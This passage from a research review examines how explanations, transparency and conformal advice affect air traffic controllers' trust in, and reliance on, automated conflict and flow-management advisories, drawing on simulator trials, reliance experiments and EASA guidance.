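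Reversing it also gets harder with time. At 480 knots, B covers 8 miles a minute, so two minutes later the controller no longer has the original choice between turning A and turning B. An explanation at that point can still help the controller judge whether the turn is working and what to do if it is not. In flow planning, the operator can change a delay even after the software has imposed it, because the flights don't leave until the next day.

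### Three days with flow managers

Flow managers tested the first prototype in June 2021, on a simulator of the European network with traffic from the summer of 2019. Valle and colleagues report that the managers spent the first of the three days on training, but Kravaris and colleagues report that they had two days to get used to the tools. The managers then completed eight exercises, in which they worked by hand, decided whether to accept the software's proposals, or monitored the software as it acted alone.

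The researchers watched the operators work, discussed the exercises with them afterwards and gave them questionnaires on workload, automation and situational awareness. The published papers give no questionnaire scores. Kravaris and colleagues analysed the results only qualitatively because of the number of operators, but they do not state that number.

The operators found it very difficult to solve every hotspot by hand, even for Madrid alone. But the simulator did not include CASA, the EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays today, so working by hand was harder than their real job. With the software's proposals, they could solve more complex hotspots. When the software acted alone, it handled light and medium overloads well but imposed very long delays when the overload was heavy or prolonged.

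Operators could not easily accept only part of a proposed solution. Valle and colleagues write that operators had to implement all of a solution or none of it. Kravaris and colleagues say that operators could select some of the measures, but that the result did not always work because each delay could depend on others elsewhere in the country.

The operators explored the detailed explanations while learning the system and consulted them much less once the exercises began. They said that at work they would not need to see every step of the calculation. They wanted summaries by sector, with figures such as the number of flights affected, instead of arguments about individual flights. They also wanted assurance that the software did not favour any airline or country.

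Operators did, however, turn to the detailed explanations when a solution was highly complex and covered a much larger area than they normally managed, for example to find out why the software had delayed a flight that was not in any of the original hotspots. This suggests that people want an explanation most when a decision surprises them, which is also when explanations would need to work if transparency is to substitute for conformal advice. The researchers did not measure whether operators understood or accepted more decisions after consulting the explanations.

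### Three days with controllers

Several months later, ENAIRE controllers tested the conflict prototype for three days. They handled two sectors near Madrid above 34,500 feet, one at a time. The traffic came from three days in 2019, and someone played the pilots. The executive controller worked without the usual coordinating controller. The researchers first put the display on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar screen so that controllers would not have to look away from the traffic.

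Controllers understood the conflicts and proposals quickly. Like the ARTIMATION experts who preferred the plainest display, they wanted less on the screen. They mainly wanted to see which aircraft were in conflict, how long they had, the separation at the CPA, the best solution and when the aircraft should return to its flight plan. They preferred to see one solution, with the option of looking for others. They found the separate picture of the conflict redundant because the radar already showed the conflict.

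Some of their objections were to the solutions themselves, so no explanation could have answered them. They wanted the software to account for how high an aircraft can fly, and to choose a descent for an aircraft already due to descend. Vouros and colleagues had not included differences in aircraft performance.

Valle and colleagues report that controllers tended to accept an instruction they disagreed with if it solved the conflict, including when the software had already carried it out. Most said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding, because they had little time and could usually rely on their own experience.

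Opinions on level 3 were mixed. Controllers thought people who only monitored would gradually lose the skill to take over. The researchers made the software malfunction in some level 3 runs, and the controllers noticed and took control every time. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained controllers. The runs could not test the effect of years of monitoring, which was what worried the controllers.

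### What supports the project's conclusions

The first conclusion in *Explainability and Trust*, a set of slides by project coordinator Cordero, is that trust matters more to the operator than explanations do. The evidence for this and the other main conclusions comes almost entirely from what operators told the researchers.

| Conclusion | Evidence from the simulations | What the researchers did not measure |
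|---|---|---|
| Operators value trust above explanations | Flow managers said they would trust a tool that worked, and already trusted CASA without knowing how it reached its answers | Trust with and without explanations |
| Many decisions explain themselves | Controllers understood proposals quickly and said the tables were enough | Whether their understanding was correct |
| Some decisions are too complex to explain in real time | Flow managers found some explanations obscure and too detailed | How much they understood at different levels of detail or time pressure |
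| People need explanations in training and certification, to build trust beforehand | Flow managers used the details more while learning than in the exercises | Whether people trained with explanations trusted the software more |
| Operators can lose trust quickly | The papers describe no test of this | Trust before and after a failure |

Flow managers' trust in CASA is good evidence that people can come to rely on an opaque system through experience. But they have used it for a long time and are familiar with delays that apply to one overloaded sector. Software that delays a flight in Barcelona to relieve a sector near Madrid may need more explanation before anyone trusts it.

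The preference for trust also depends on what counts as an explanation. Operators wanted to preview a solution's effects, and Valle and colleagues conclude that they valued this more than explanations. But Chen and colleagues include predicting what will follow among the three things a transparent display should do. The operators seem to have rejected details of the calculation while still wanting to know its consequences.

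In CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, Cordero compares explaining automated decisions to explaining chess moves. Some moves need no explanation, some need a little or a lot, and others would need an explanation too complex to help, so the user has to trust the logic behind them. TAPAS therefore recommends detailed explanations before operations, when a trainee can study past decisions or a regulator can check how the software behaves. During operations, it recommends showing little more than a solution's likely effects, while letting the operator trace the solution back to the flights and measures behind it if there is time.

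This division fits what the flow managers did, but they might have read less as the exercises went on for several reasons. They may have learned how the software worked, as the project supposes, but they may also have been too busy or found that the lists of arguments did not answer their questions. With one or two days of practice, they can hardly have built the kind of trust Cordero has in mind. An experiment could train one group with explanations and another without, then compare how well each judged the software's decisions at work, but TAPAS did not do this.

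Official summaries of the project differ on how much explanation controllers need. After the flow trials, the SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that the results helped confirm that explainability is key to developing trust. SESAR JU's *TAPAS*, a later summary, states that a controller needs a deeper understanding of the software's solutions than an operator whose work is not safety-critical. In the simulations, though, controllers had less explanation than flow managers and were satisfied with it. Controllers may well need the deeper understanding because mistakes are more dangerous in their work, but they have to gain most of it before they start work at the radar.

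CORDIS also quotes Cordero as saying that observation and feedback "indicated impressive user acceptance", but it gives no acceptance rate. It reports that the project's technology had only partly reached the second of nine readiness levels.

### Conformance was not controlled

The researchers did not first record how each operator would solve a problem and then compare solutions that matched the operator's own with solutions that did not. They also do not report testing the same solutions without the explanations. The simulations therefore varied neither conformance nor transparency, and an experiment needs to vary both to show that transparency can replace conformance.

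Still, the controllers were willing to accept solutions they disagreed with, which were non-conformal by their own account. They may have done so because the tables showed that the solutions would work. But they also said that more information would have made little difference, and at level 3 they could accept a solution by doing nothing. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment had also often accepted unfamiliar solutions, with only a diagram of the safe headings. Without a count of how often the TAPAS controllers accepted solutions they disagreed with, or a simpler display for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the tables made them more likely to accept.

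## Whether transparency helps controllers reject wrong advice

In MUFASA, the trainee experiment and MAHALO, the advice was always safe, so a controller who rejected it lost some efficiency at worst. Software in daily use will sometimes give unsafe advice, because it has the wrong data or does not account for an aircraft. A display that leads controllers to accept more advice could then make traffic less safe.

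### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) uses the established terms "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

Suppose controllers receive 100 advisories, of which 80 are safe and 20 would lead to a loss of separation. The table gives invented results for two displays.

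| | Display 1 | Display 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 78 |
| Right advice rejected (disuse) | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 16 | 2 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 96% |

With display 1, controllers accept four in five advisories whether the advice is right or wrong, so they are not telling the two apart. They issue 16 unsafe instructions with display 1 and two with display 2. The overall acceptance rate is the same for both displays, so it does not reveal this difference.

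Researchers therefore measure two rates. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that they reject. The acceptance rate mixes them:

acceptance rate = share of right advice × hit rate + share of wrong advice × (1 − correct rejection rate)

When wrong advice is rare, the overall acceptance rate depends little on how controllers handle it. Suppose 99% of the advice is right and controllers accept 95% of the right advice. A display that raises the share of wrong advice they reject from 20% to 90% would then lower overall acceptance by only 0.7 percentage points. Researchers would probably miss the change, and if they were aiming for higher acceptance, they would count it against the safer display.

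### How a position error changes the diagram

The accuracy of the solution space diagram depends on the aircraft positions used to draw it. Aircraft increasingly determine their own positions and broadcast them through a system called ADS-B, and future software may combine these reports with ground radar. In *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) cite field studies that found differences of up to 7.5 nautical miles between ADS-B and radar positions. Late or missing messages usually make an aircraft's reported position lag behind its real one.

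In the 20-mile crossing used earlier, A flies west and B flies north on course to collide. With such a lag, the radar symbol still shows B in the right place, but the software draws the diagram from a broadcast position 7.5 miles behind B.

| | From B's real position | From B's broadcast position |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from A to B | 20 miles | 25.9 miles |
| Direction from A to B | 225 degrees | 213 degrees |
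| Headings blocked for A at 260 knots | 241 to 299 degrees | 224 to 269 degrees |
| CPA if A continues west (270 degrees) | 0 miles | 5.3 miles |
| CPA if A turns right to 285 degrees | 2.6 miles | 8.6 miles |

The diagram shows A just outside the no-go zone, although A is about to hit B. If A's exit point lies on a heading of 285 degrees, the software could advise a turn towards it, and the controller would see that heading well clear of the zone. Every heading between 269 and 299 degrees looks free but leads to a loss of separation.

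The controller's only clue is that the triangle points in the wrong direction. It should open towards B's symbol on the radar picture, but here it points about 12 degrees to one side. The mismatch would be less than 6 degrees if B were 50 miles away, and Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues consider it too small to notice beyond that distance. Overlapping triangles also hide the mismatch in busy traffic.

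### Sixteen people and one faulty aircraft

Sixteen students and staff at Delft took part in an experiment on whether people would catch such errors more often if the display made it easier to match triangles to aircraft. They knew the diagram well, but none had worked as a controller. All of them could open the diagram for any aircraft. For eight of them, the display also explicitly linked triangles to aircraft. Clicking on a triangle highlighted the matching aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle.

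Participants supervised software that appeared to resolve conflicts and send aircraft to their exit points, but the researchers had scripted all its advice in advance. Each advisory stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, and in that time participants rated their agreement with it and accepted or rejected it. If they did nothing, the software carried it out. They could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory, whether or not they had accepted the advice.

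Each participant completed four measured scenarios, two with orderly traffic and two with more complex traffic, mixed with three that contained no advice. The simulation ran at three times normal speed, with about eleven aircraft in the sector, all at the same altitude. In one scenario of each traffic type, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 miles behind its real one, which made three of the four advisories wrong. Participants knew position errors could occur and that they should check for them, but not which aircraft would be affected or how.

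The participants also thought aloud so the researchers could record whether each one had diagnosed the fault. To count as a success, a participant had to identify the aircraft and explain that its reported position lagged behind the radar.

In complex traffic, people with the links diagnosed the fault significantly more often (p = .046), but this promising result is far from secure. The test statistic is consistent with about seven of eight people succeeding with the links and three of eight without them. If those counts are right, an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives a p-value of about .12.

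Better diagnosis did not lead to clearly better decisions. The group with the links rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference was not significant, and both groups often accepted wrong advice. Only three of the sixteen participants rejected nearly all the wrong advisories, two who had the links and one who did not. One person in each group accepted every wrong advisory.

Many participants had a reason to accept advice whether or not they believed it. Ten of the sixteen, including most of those with the links, tried to take control of as much of the traffic as possible. Any response to an advisory gave them control of the aircraft, so they could accept the advice and then direct the aircraft as they chose. The accept button was also above the reject button, which may have encouraged this. Someone could therefore recognise the fault, accept the unsafe advice and correct it seconds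 later. The researchers conclude that acceptance and rejection were poor measures of whether people had detected the fault.

Participants gave the advice lower agreement ratings when there was a fault (p = .019), so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong. But in orderly traffic, the group with the links gave lower ratings whether or not there was a fault, which looks more like general scepticism than an ability to pick out bad advice.

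The links did not save effort either. In orderly traffic with a fault, people who had them took longer to respond (p = .046) and opened more diagrams (p = .035), although the researchers had expected the opposite. Workload ratings rose when there was a fault but did not differ between the groups. Most people used the links by pointing at one aircraft after another. Three found a quicker method, clicking first on the triangles near the advised heading. They included the two people with links who rejected nearly all the wrong advice. Training people in that method might have helped more than the links alone did.

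Some participants misdiagnosed the fault and judged the advice to be better than it was. They thought the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its track, which would make the triangle too wide or too narrow, and concluded that the advice was merely inefficient. They accepted it and adjusted the margin, then had to intervene again when the real problem appeared.

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues see a dilemma in these results. A display of limits can help people judge advice, but it also shows them every alternative and so gives them more reasons to disagree, even when the advice is right. This is close to the exposure argument. Their experiment cannot show whether the diagram helps people catch wrong advice, because every participant had the diagram.

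### Advice that overlooks a third aircraft

Software can also give bad advice when its position data are correct. Suppose it advises aircraft A to climb, which solves the conflict with B but takes A into the path of a third aircraft, C. An ordinary radar screen shows the traffic from above and gives altitudes only as numbers, so the controller has to work out that A will climb through C's level.

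Trapsilawati studied this kind of failure in Singapore. The extra display was a vertical situation display, a side view of the traffic that plots altitude against distance along the ground. It draws the aircraft's planned path and the recommended manoeuvre, so a controller can see that the climb runs into C. The display does not explain why the software chose a climb. Like the solution space diagram, it shows the traffic situation, but in the vertical dimension, which the diagram leaves out.

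*Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2017) reports that both the advice and the vertical display improved performance and situation awareness, even when the advice was sometimes wrong. This was true for novices and professionals, in light and heavy traffic. *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that conflict resolution was 13.7% better and workload 46.4% lower with the advice than without it.

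The first failure is the most revealing, because the controller does not expect it. Wickens (2021) combined two of these experiments in a talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. The 48 participants had some air traffic control experience and worked through several blocks of reliable advice before the software directed an aircraft into other traffic. In the unreliable condition, one advisory in six was wrong. Half the participants had the vertical display.

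People without the vertical display resolved far fewer conflicts when the advice first failed than when it was right. The display reduced that loss by 30%, according to the 2021 paper. It also slightly improved performance when the advice was right, so it protected against bad advice without reducing the benefits of good advice, the "free lunch" Wickens had hoped for.

This is the best evidence that showing controllers more of the situation can protect them from wrong advice. The researchers also measured whether the aircraft stayed apart, which is an advantage over measuring acceptance rates. But the key comparison involves 48 events, because each person can have only one first failure. The vertical display also always showed correct information, so, as Wickens notes, the experiments did not test what happens when the display itself fails, which was the problem the participants in Delft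 faced.

### Experiments with other kinds of automation

Reviews of transparency in other fields disagree about how much it helps. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, several reviews found that people use automation more accurately when they can see more of its reasoning, without taking longer or feeling more workload. These include van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's (2024) review of 17 studies, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, and Sargent, Walters and Wickens's (2023) review of 81 studies, *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*.

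Rajabiyazdi (2023) is much more doubtful in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Rajabiyazdi took 46 eligible experiments, grouped those that changed the display in comparable ways, such as by adding one type of information, and averaged their effect sizes. One such analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improved performance on average. Experiments in similar settings even found opposite effects.

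The reviews disagree partly because they count different things as transparency. A side view of the traffic and a list of a decision tree's tests both add information, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect, so an average over such different displays is of limited use to someone designing one for controllers. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet averaged the results for workload and trust, or checked for publication bias, which tends to make effects look larger than they are.

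A series of experiments on military vehicles comes closer to the controller's decision, because participants had to accept or reject advice that was sometimes wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The plainer display showed how important fuel, travel time and avoiding detection were for the mission. The fuller one also showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's score and how conditions such as rain would affect it. With the fuller display, participants decided more accurately and faster, and reported lower workload.

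People can become more accurate without catching more errors. Two earlier experiments in the series, which the same paper reviews, found that transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the software. They got better at telling right advice from wrong, mostly by accepting more of the right advice. If display 1 in the invented example raised the number of right advisories accepted from 64 to 78 and changed nothing else, correct decisions would rise from 68% to 82%, but controllers would still pass on 16 unsafe instructions. In another experiment (Bhaskara et al., 2021), transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

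### When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

A display can help a controller reject wrong advice only if it includes something that the error has not affected. An explanation is most dangerous when it comes from the same faulty data as the advice. In the crossing with the lagging position, a text like MAHALO's would give a CPA of 8.6 miles for the turn to 285 degrees, and both the diagram and a table of predicted consequences would match it. All three would reassure the controller because they repeat the same mistake, and only the radar symbol could reveal it. In the Singapore experiments, the advice was wrong but the side view was right, so the two visibly contradicted each other.

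People also have to look at the information, and they do so less when the software usually works. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each block of missions. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high, perhaps because they didn't examine the explanations when they expected the software to be right. The experiments in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) also showed a trend for transparency to help more when the software was less reliable. Transparency may therefore help less in air traffic control, where software would have to be highly reliable before controllers were allowed to use it.

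Time pressure makes it harder to check advice. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* compared decisions made under limits of 25 and 12 seconds. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm from having less time. The shorter limit is close to the 15 seconds that controllers had in MUFASA.

In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), transparency made students more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention. Controllers might benefit more, since their job demands that skill, but the experiment did not include any.

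Researchers have tried several ways of making people check more carefully, with little success:

- Telling participants on each mission whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy overall. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice.
- In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust did not match the software's reliability received a message telling them to slow down and check. It added nothing to the benefit of transparency.
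- Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much information they saw. They were no more accurate than people with a fixed display.

The last result suggests a risk in designs like TAPAS's, which show the details only when the controller asks for them, since a controller who sees nothing wrong with an advisory has no reason to ask.

### What safe advice could not show

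Westin and colleagues gave their trainees only safe advice, so they could measure disuse (rejecting good advice) but not misuse (accepting bad advice). Trainees accepted advice at the same rate with both displays, but the displays could still differ greatly in safety, because the study did not test whether the fuller triangle helped trainees spot bad advice.

MAHALO's results are ambiguous for the same reason. Its advisories were all safe, so controllers' readiness to change those whose margin did not suit them looks like a drawback of transparency. If some advisories had been unsafe, this readiness might have prevented a loss of separation. It might also have made no difference, if controllers were reacting to the margin and not checking for errors.

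TAPAS's controllers did catch every malfunction, but the malfunctions may have been obvious on any display.

Testing controllers with safe advice also makes conformance look better than it is, because it hides the risk that they will accept familiar advice when it is wrong. Controllers in MUFASA responded faster to their own solutions, which could mean that they recognised a good solution or that they examined it less.

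To test whether transparency helps controllers reject wrong advice, researchers would have to include wrong advisories in all four combinations of conformance and transparency. This would take many advisories if wrong advice is to remain rare enough to be surprising. With 32 controllers, 18 advisories each and one in six wrong, as in Singapore, the experiment would include 96 wrong advisories, or 24 per combination. Only 32 of these would be the first a controller saw, or eight per combination.

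## What to explain and when: the controller's own plan, adjustable margins and training

A controller who rejects safe advice often has another solution in mind. None of the displays in MAHALO, ARTIMATION or TAPAS explained why the software's solution was better than the controller's. Researchers have since proposed several ways to make unfamiliar advice easier to accept, most of which remain untested. Some change the explanation or its timing, and others change the advice itself.

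### Comparing the advice with the controller's plan

Westin and colleagues want future systems to give contrastive explanations, which compare the advice with the controller's own plan. Fennedy and colleagues think these explanations matter most in training and when a tool is new, because controllers do not yet know how the software works.

In the right-angle crossing with both aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point, the software advises turning B 15 degrees right, straight towards its exit point. A's exit point is 80 miles ahead on its present track, so a controller who turns A has to turn it back halfway. Three controllers might each prefer a different solution:

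| Solution | Added distance | Separation at the CPA | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: turn B 15 degrees right | None | 7.4 miles | 1 |
| First controller: turn A 15 degrees left, then back | 2.8 miles | 7.4 miles | 2 |
| Second controller: turn A 20 degrees left, then back | 5.1 miles | 9.8 miles | 2 |
| Third controller: climb A by 1,000 feet | None | 1,000 feet vertically | 1, if A can stay at the new level |

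The first controller could see the message "Turning B saves 2.8 miles and one instruction, with the same separation." It takes about three seconds to read, and every part of the comparison favours the software.

The second controller needs a different explanation. Turning B saves 5.1 miles and one instruction, but the aircraft pass 2.4 miles closer together. A controller who wants the wider gap can understand this and still reject the advisory. For the third controller, turning B saves neither distance nor instructions. The software would have to give another reason, such as the fuel A burns in the climb, or present the controller's plan as equally good.

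The software therefore needs the controller's own plan before it can generate the explanation. It could show all three comparisons instead, but the controller would have to read them while the aircraft converge.

### Finding out what the controller would do

The software could predict the controller's plan from their past solutions, as conformal software does. MAHALO's 36 solutions per controller were too few to train stable personal networks, and Cocchioni and colleagues suggest adding artificial examples.

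A contrastive explanation needs less precision than a conformal advisory. To compare its advice with the first controller's plan, the software has to predict that the controller would turn A left and leave about 7 miles, but not the exact heading or moment of the turn. If the prediction is wrong, the controller still wastes time reading about a plan they never had.

The software could also wait until the controller reveals the plan. If the controller starts to enter a left turn for A, the software can compare that turn with its own advice without predicting the plan. But by then the controller has largely decided, and Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before that point. A designer therefore has to choose between having the software predict the plan early and having it advise against a decision the controller has largely made.

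A third option is to let controllers state their preferences in ordinary words. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) describes studies in which a language model passes these preferences to conventional conflict-solving software. For safety, the model may only filter or rank the solutions that the software has found. The paper lists recurring problems with language models in air traffic control, including invented facts, slow responses and no explicit alignment with controllers' preferences.

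Controllers may not read even a correct comparison. Fennedy and colleagues asked their eight controllers to imagine disagreeing with an AI that advised moving two aircraft when they thought a single turn would be enough. The controllers were more likely to reject that advice than accept it, and only half said they would need an explanation. One thought an explanation could completely change their decision, while another saw little use for one after rejecting the advice.

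Five of the eight also saw no need for explanations when they doubted a new system as a whole, partly because they would doubt its explanations too. Contrastive explanations may therefore work best for controllers who already trust the software somewhat. An experiment could test this by recording each controller's plan, then giving the same non-conformal advice with and without a comparison to that plan.

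### A margin the controller can set

Designers could instead remove one common source of disagreement by letting the controller set a preferred separation, within limits. The software would then look for the most efficient solution that provides it. Westin and colleagues consider the separation margin the most promising setting to adjust, because MAHALO's controllers seemed to respond better when the advised CPA was close to their own.

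The software could also show what a wider margin costs. If it turns A and brings it back halfway along the 80-mile route, the extra distance for a margin of *m* miles is:

added distance = 80 × *m*² / (1,600 − *m*²)

A 5-mile margin adds 1.3 miles to the route, an 8-mile margin 3.3 and a 10-mile margin 5.3, so doubling the margin from 5 to 10 miles roughly quadruples the detour. A controller who moves the setting from 8 to 10 miles would see the detour for each such conflict grow by 2 miles, which is easier to weigh than an advisory that brings aircraft closer together than the controller likes.

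Adjusting the margin does not resolve other disagreements, such as which aircraft to turn. If a controller asks for 7 miles but wants to turn A, the software will still advise turning B. Cocchioni and colleagues note that the choice of aircraft matters to some controllers but not to others.

A single number may not describe even one controller's buffers, since the Maastricht controllers left larger ones when they were busy. Controllers would have to change the setting when they had the least time, or the software would have to change it for them.

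MAHALO did not give controllers such a setting. Nunes and colleagues had planned a related design, a hybrid agent that would combine the conformal and optimised models, but the final experiment used only the separate models. In the closest test, by Guleria and colleagues, controllers liked a compromise between conformance and efficiency almost as much as fully conformal advice. The researchers chose that compromise, so the test does not show how controllers would use a setting of their own.

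### Starting with familiar advice

Westin suggested starting with conformal advice and reducing the conformance later. As Westin and colleagues explained in 2015, controllers may not use a tool until they trust it, but that trust may come only with use. Familiar advice would get them started. Later, the software would serve more as a training tool, showing them better solutions than their usual ones.

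For the first controller, the software might first advise a 15-degree left turn for A. Some months later, it could advise 12 degrees, which cuts the detour from 2.8 miles to 1.8 and the CPA from 7.4 miles to 5.9. Eventually it would advise turning B.

The margin can shrink gradually, but the advice switches abruptly from turning aircraft A to turning aircraft B. The proposal assumes that the trust controllers gain from familiar advice will carry over to the first advisory to turn aircraft B.

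Controllers' trust in conformal advisories may not reflect the quality of the advice. Suppose a controller's usual solution is poor in 10 out of 100 conflicts. Software that copies the controller gives poor advice in the same 10, but the controller would have done the same and so considers all 100 advisories sensible. This trust depends on resemblance and would be just as high if the software could not find better solutions. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that conformance does not indicate the quality of a decision.

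Controllers would have better grounds for trust if the software included some efficient but unfamiliar solutions from the start and showed how they turned out. But that would cause some of the early discomfort the proposal is meant to avoid.

Personalized advice could also complicate handovers, because the controller taking over has to understand what the previous one was doing and why. This may be harder if their software has encouraged different habits, and Westin and colleagues count it among the arguments for keeping everyone's tools alike.

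They offered the gradual reduction as a hypothesis. Testing it would require following controllers for months, but their experiments lasted a few weeks and kept the types of advice fixed.

### Explanations on request and in training

Designers can also leave the advice unchanged and let the controller decide when to see an explanation. One controller whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. Others wanted to switch explanations on and off, or to preview the result of accepting an advisory. They needed only a few keywords naming the two aircraft and their headings, not full sentences.

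Cocchioni and colleagues distinguish explanations that the controller requests with a button from those the system offers when it detects disagreement. An automatic explanation could reach a controller who would never press the button, but it could also interrupt at a bad moment. A button alone may not improve decisions, since choosing how much to see did not make people more accurate in the uncrewed-vehicle experiments.

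Explanations are more established in training. All eight controllers said explanations had been very important when they were learning the job. Instructors pause the simulator to explain a complicated situation, point at the radar screen while they talk, and sketch the traffic on a form after a live session. But instructors differ in how they explain the same situation, and one controller said it was hard to explain skills that had become automatic.

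Software could supply the same explanation every time. The agent in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* records, for each conflict, the type of problem it identified, the strategy it picked from a ranked list and the resulting changes to the flight plans. The designers intend instructors and controllers to move back and forth through this history after an exercise and judge whether the agent chose as an expert would.

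This resembles TAPAS's proposal to give detailed explanations before operations. If controllers learn in training why the software tends to turn the aircraft whose exit lies to one side, they may later recognise that reason from the advisory alone. If so, training could make non-conformal advice understandable without adding anything to the radar screen. Two of the eight controllers said they would want explanations to learn from the AI or compare similar conflicts, mainly after the live traffic had gone. But none of these studies tested whether such training helps controllers with unfamiliar advice.

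### Prototypes from 2026

The UK's Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has shown controllers two agents that explain themselves in different levels of detail. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* calls them Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules and decides only its next instruction. Falcon plans the routes of several aircraft together and draws those plans on the screen. Both mark the aircraft they consider relevant.

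Controllers generally found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans but said there was "a lot to interpret". Hawk also puzzled them when it kept steering one aircraft that a competent controller would have let return to its own navigation, and the display did not show why.

The controllers' trust depended on whether the agents controlled traffic well by professional standards. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. The display lowered trust by making this fault easier to see. These findings are preliminary, and the study includes no acceptance rates.

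Other researchers are working on explanations for software that learns by trial and error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) discusses SHAP and LIME, two of the methods ARTIMATION used for delays, as ways to show how much an aircraft's speed, altitude or position influenced the advice. It also stresses that explanations must be accurate and fast. From a list of influential inputs, the controller might learn that B's position mattered, but not why turning B is better than turning A.

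Language models could put such a comparison into words, but fluent wording is poor evidence of sound reasoning. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in the controller's role in multi-turn exchanges. The best one scored 0.31 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely its wording matched a human controller's (identical text scores 1). That score alone proves little, because a safe instruction can differ from the human controller's in its wording or its solution.

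A second result is more relevant to explanations. Given an example transcript, eight of the nine models sounded more like controllers, but automated judges did not score their answers any higher. The models had apparently copied the style without making better decisions. Performance recovered for all nine when the researchers supplied the true conversation so far instead of letting the models build on their own earlier answers, which suggests that early errors had been accumulating.

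The researchers recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them for work such as drafting routine messages or supporting training simulators. They tested only these nine models and did not ask them to explain a solution from reliable conflict-solving software, which is an easier task than controlling traffic. Their results still suggest that, for such explanations, the software should supply the miles, margins and instruction counts, and the language model should only phrase them.

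### The joint guidelines

The MAHALO and ARTIMATION teams turned their results into a shared set of guidelines, which Cocchioni and colleagues published in 2023. The guidelines cover the design of the AI, personalisation, transparency and the way people interact with the system. The main ones on personalisation and transparency vary a good deal in how much evidence supports them:

| Guideline | Evidence from the two projects |
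|---|---|
| Use the target separation to personalise advice | MAHALO's comparison of controllers by preferred margin, which was exploratory |
| Expect personalised systems to need less transparency | Swedish controllers said they understood personal advice from a line alone |
| Give advice before the controller has decided | Neither project varied the timing separately |
| Optimise the solution, but take the controller's preferences into account | MAHALO tested personal and optimised advice, but no mixture |
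| Explain a solution that departs from the controller's preference | Neither project tested such an explanation |
| Use transparency for tasks without time pressure | Controllers' opinions in the ARTIMATION trial |
| Increase transparency where the controller and the system differ | MAHALO expected this to help, but its displays did not clearly do so |
| Fit explanations to the individual user | Neither project tested this |

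Two of these guidelines are in tension. Controllers and software are likely to disagree over live conflicts. According to one guideline, explanations should be most useful in these cases, but according to another, there is too little time for them. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that showing the resulting separation would be enough in urgent cases. MAHALO's fullest display did show it, but this did not make controllers more favourable on average.

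The researchers also warn in their guidelines that a solution can be optimal by the software's criteria and still be wrong for the sector, so they want controllers to help choose what the software optimises. That might prevent some disagreements that no explanation could settle. TAPAS's controllers, for example, complained that its software ignored how high an aircraft could fly.

### What European rules ask for

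The team presented the guidelines to experts at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which is drafting rules for AI in aviation. EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and auditors from operational explanations for users such as controllers. Fennedy and colleagues report that EASA expects operational explanations to be understandable, reliable and relevant, and given at a suitable time and level of detail.

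EASA (2026) repeated, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Users should be able to understand the system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. EASA added that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs a workable role, with training and the means to override the system.

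EASA's March 2024 concept paper contains the most specific text on disagreement. It says that designers should give a system the ability to "propose alternative solutions and support its positions", and that the system should choose what information to use in its argument and how to present it. This comes close to requiring contrastive explanation, but EASA intends it for systems that work towards agreement with their user. EASA places such collaboration at level 2 of its scale and tools that only assist a person's decision at level 1.

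For systems that use spoken language, the same paper calls for ways to detect and repair misunderstandings, such as letting the user ask for clarification. It also warns that people may expect too much of a system that talks like a human.

None of EASA's texts on AI is yet a binding rule that a conflict-advisory tool must explain itself to the controller:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
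| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding law, with duties that take effect in stages |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposal |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Consultation draft |

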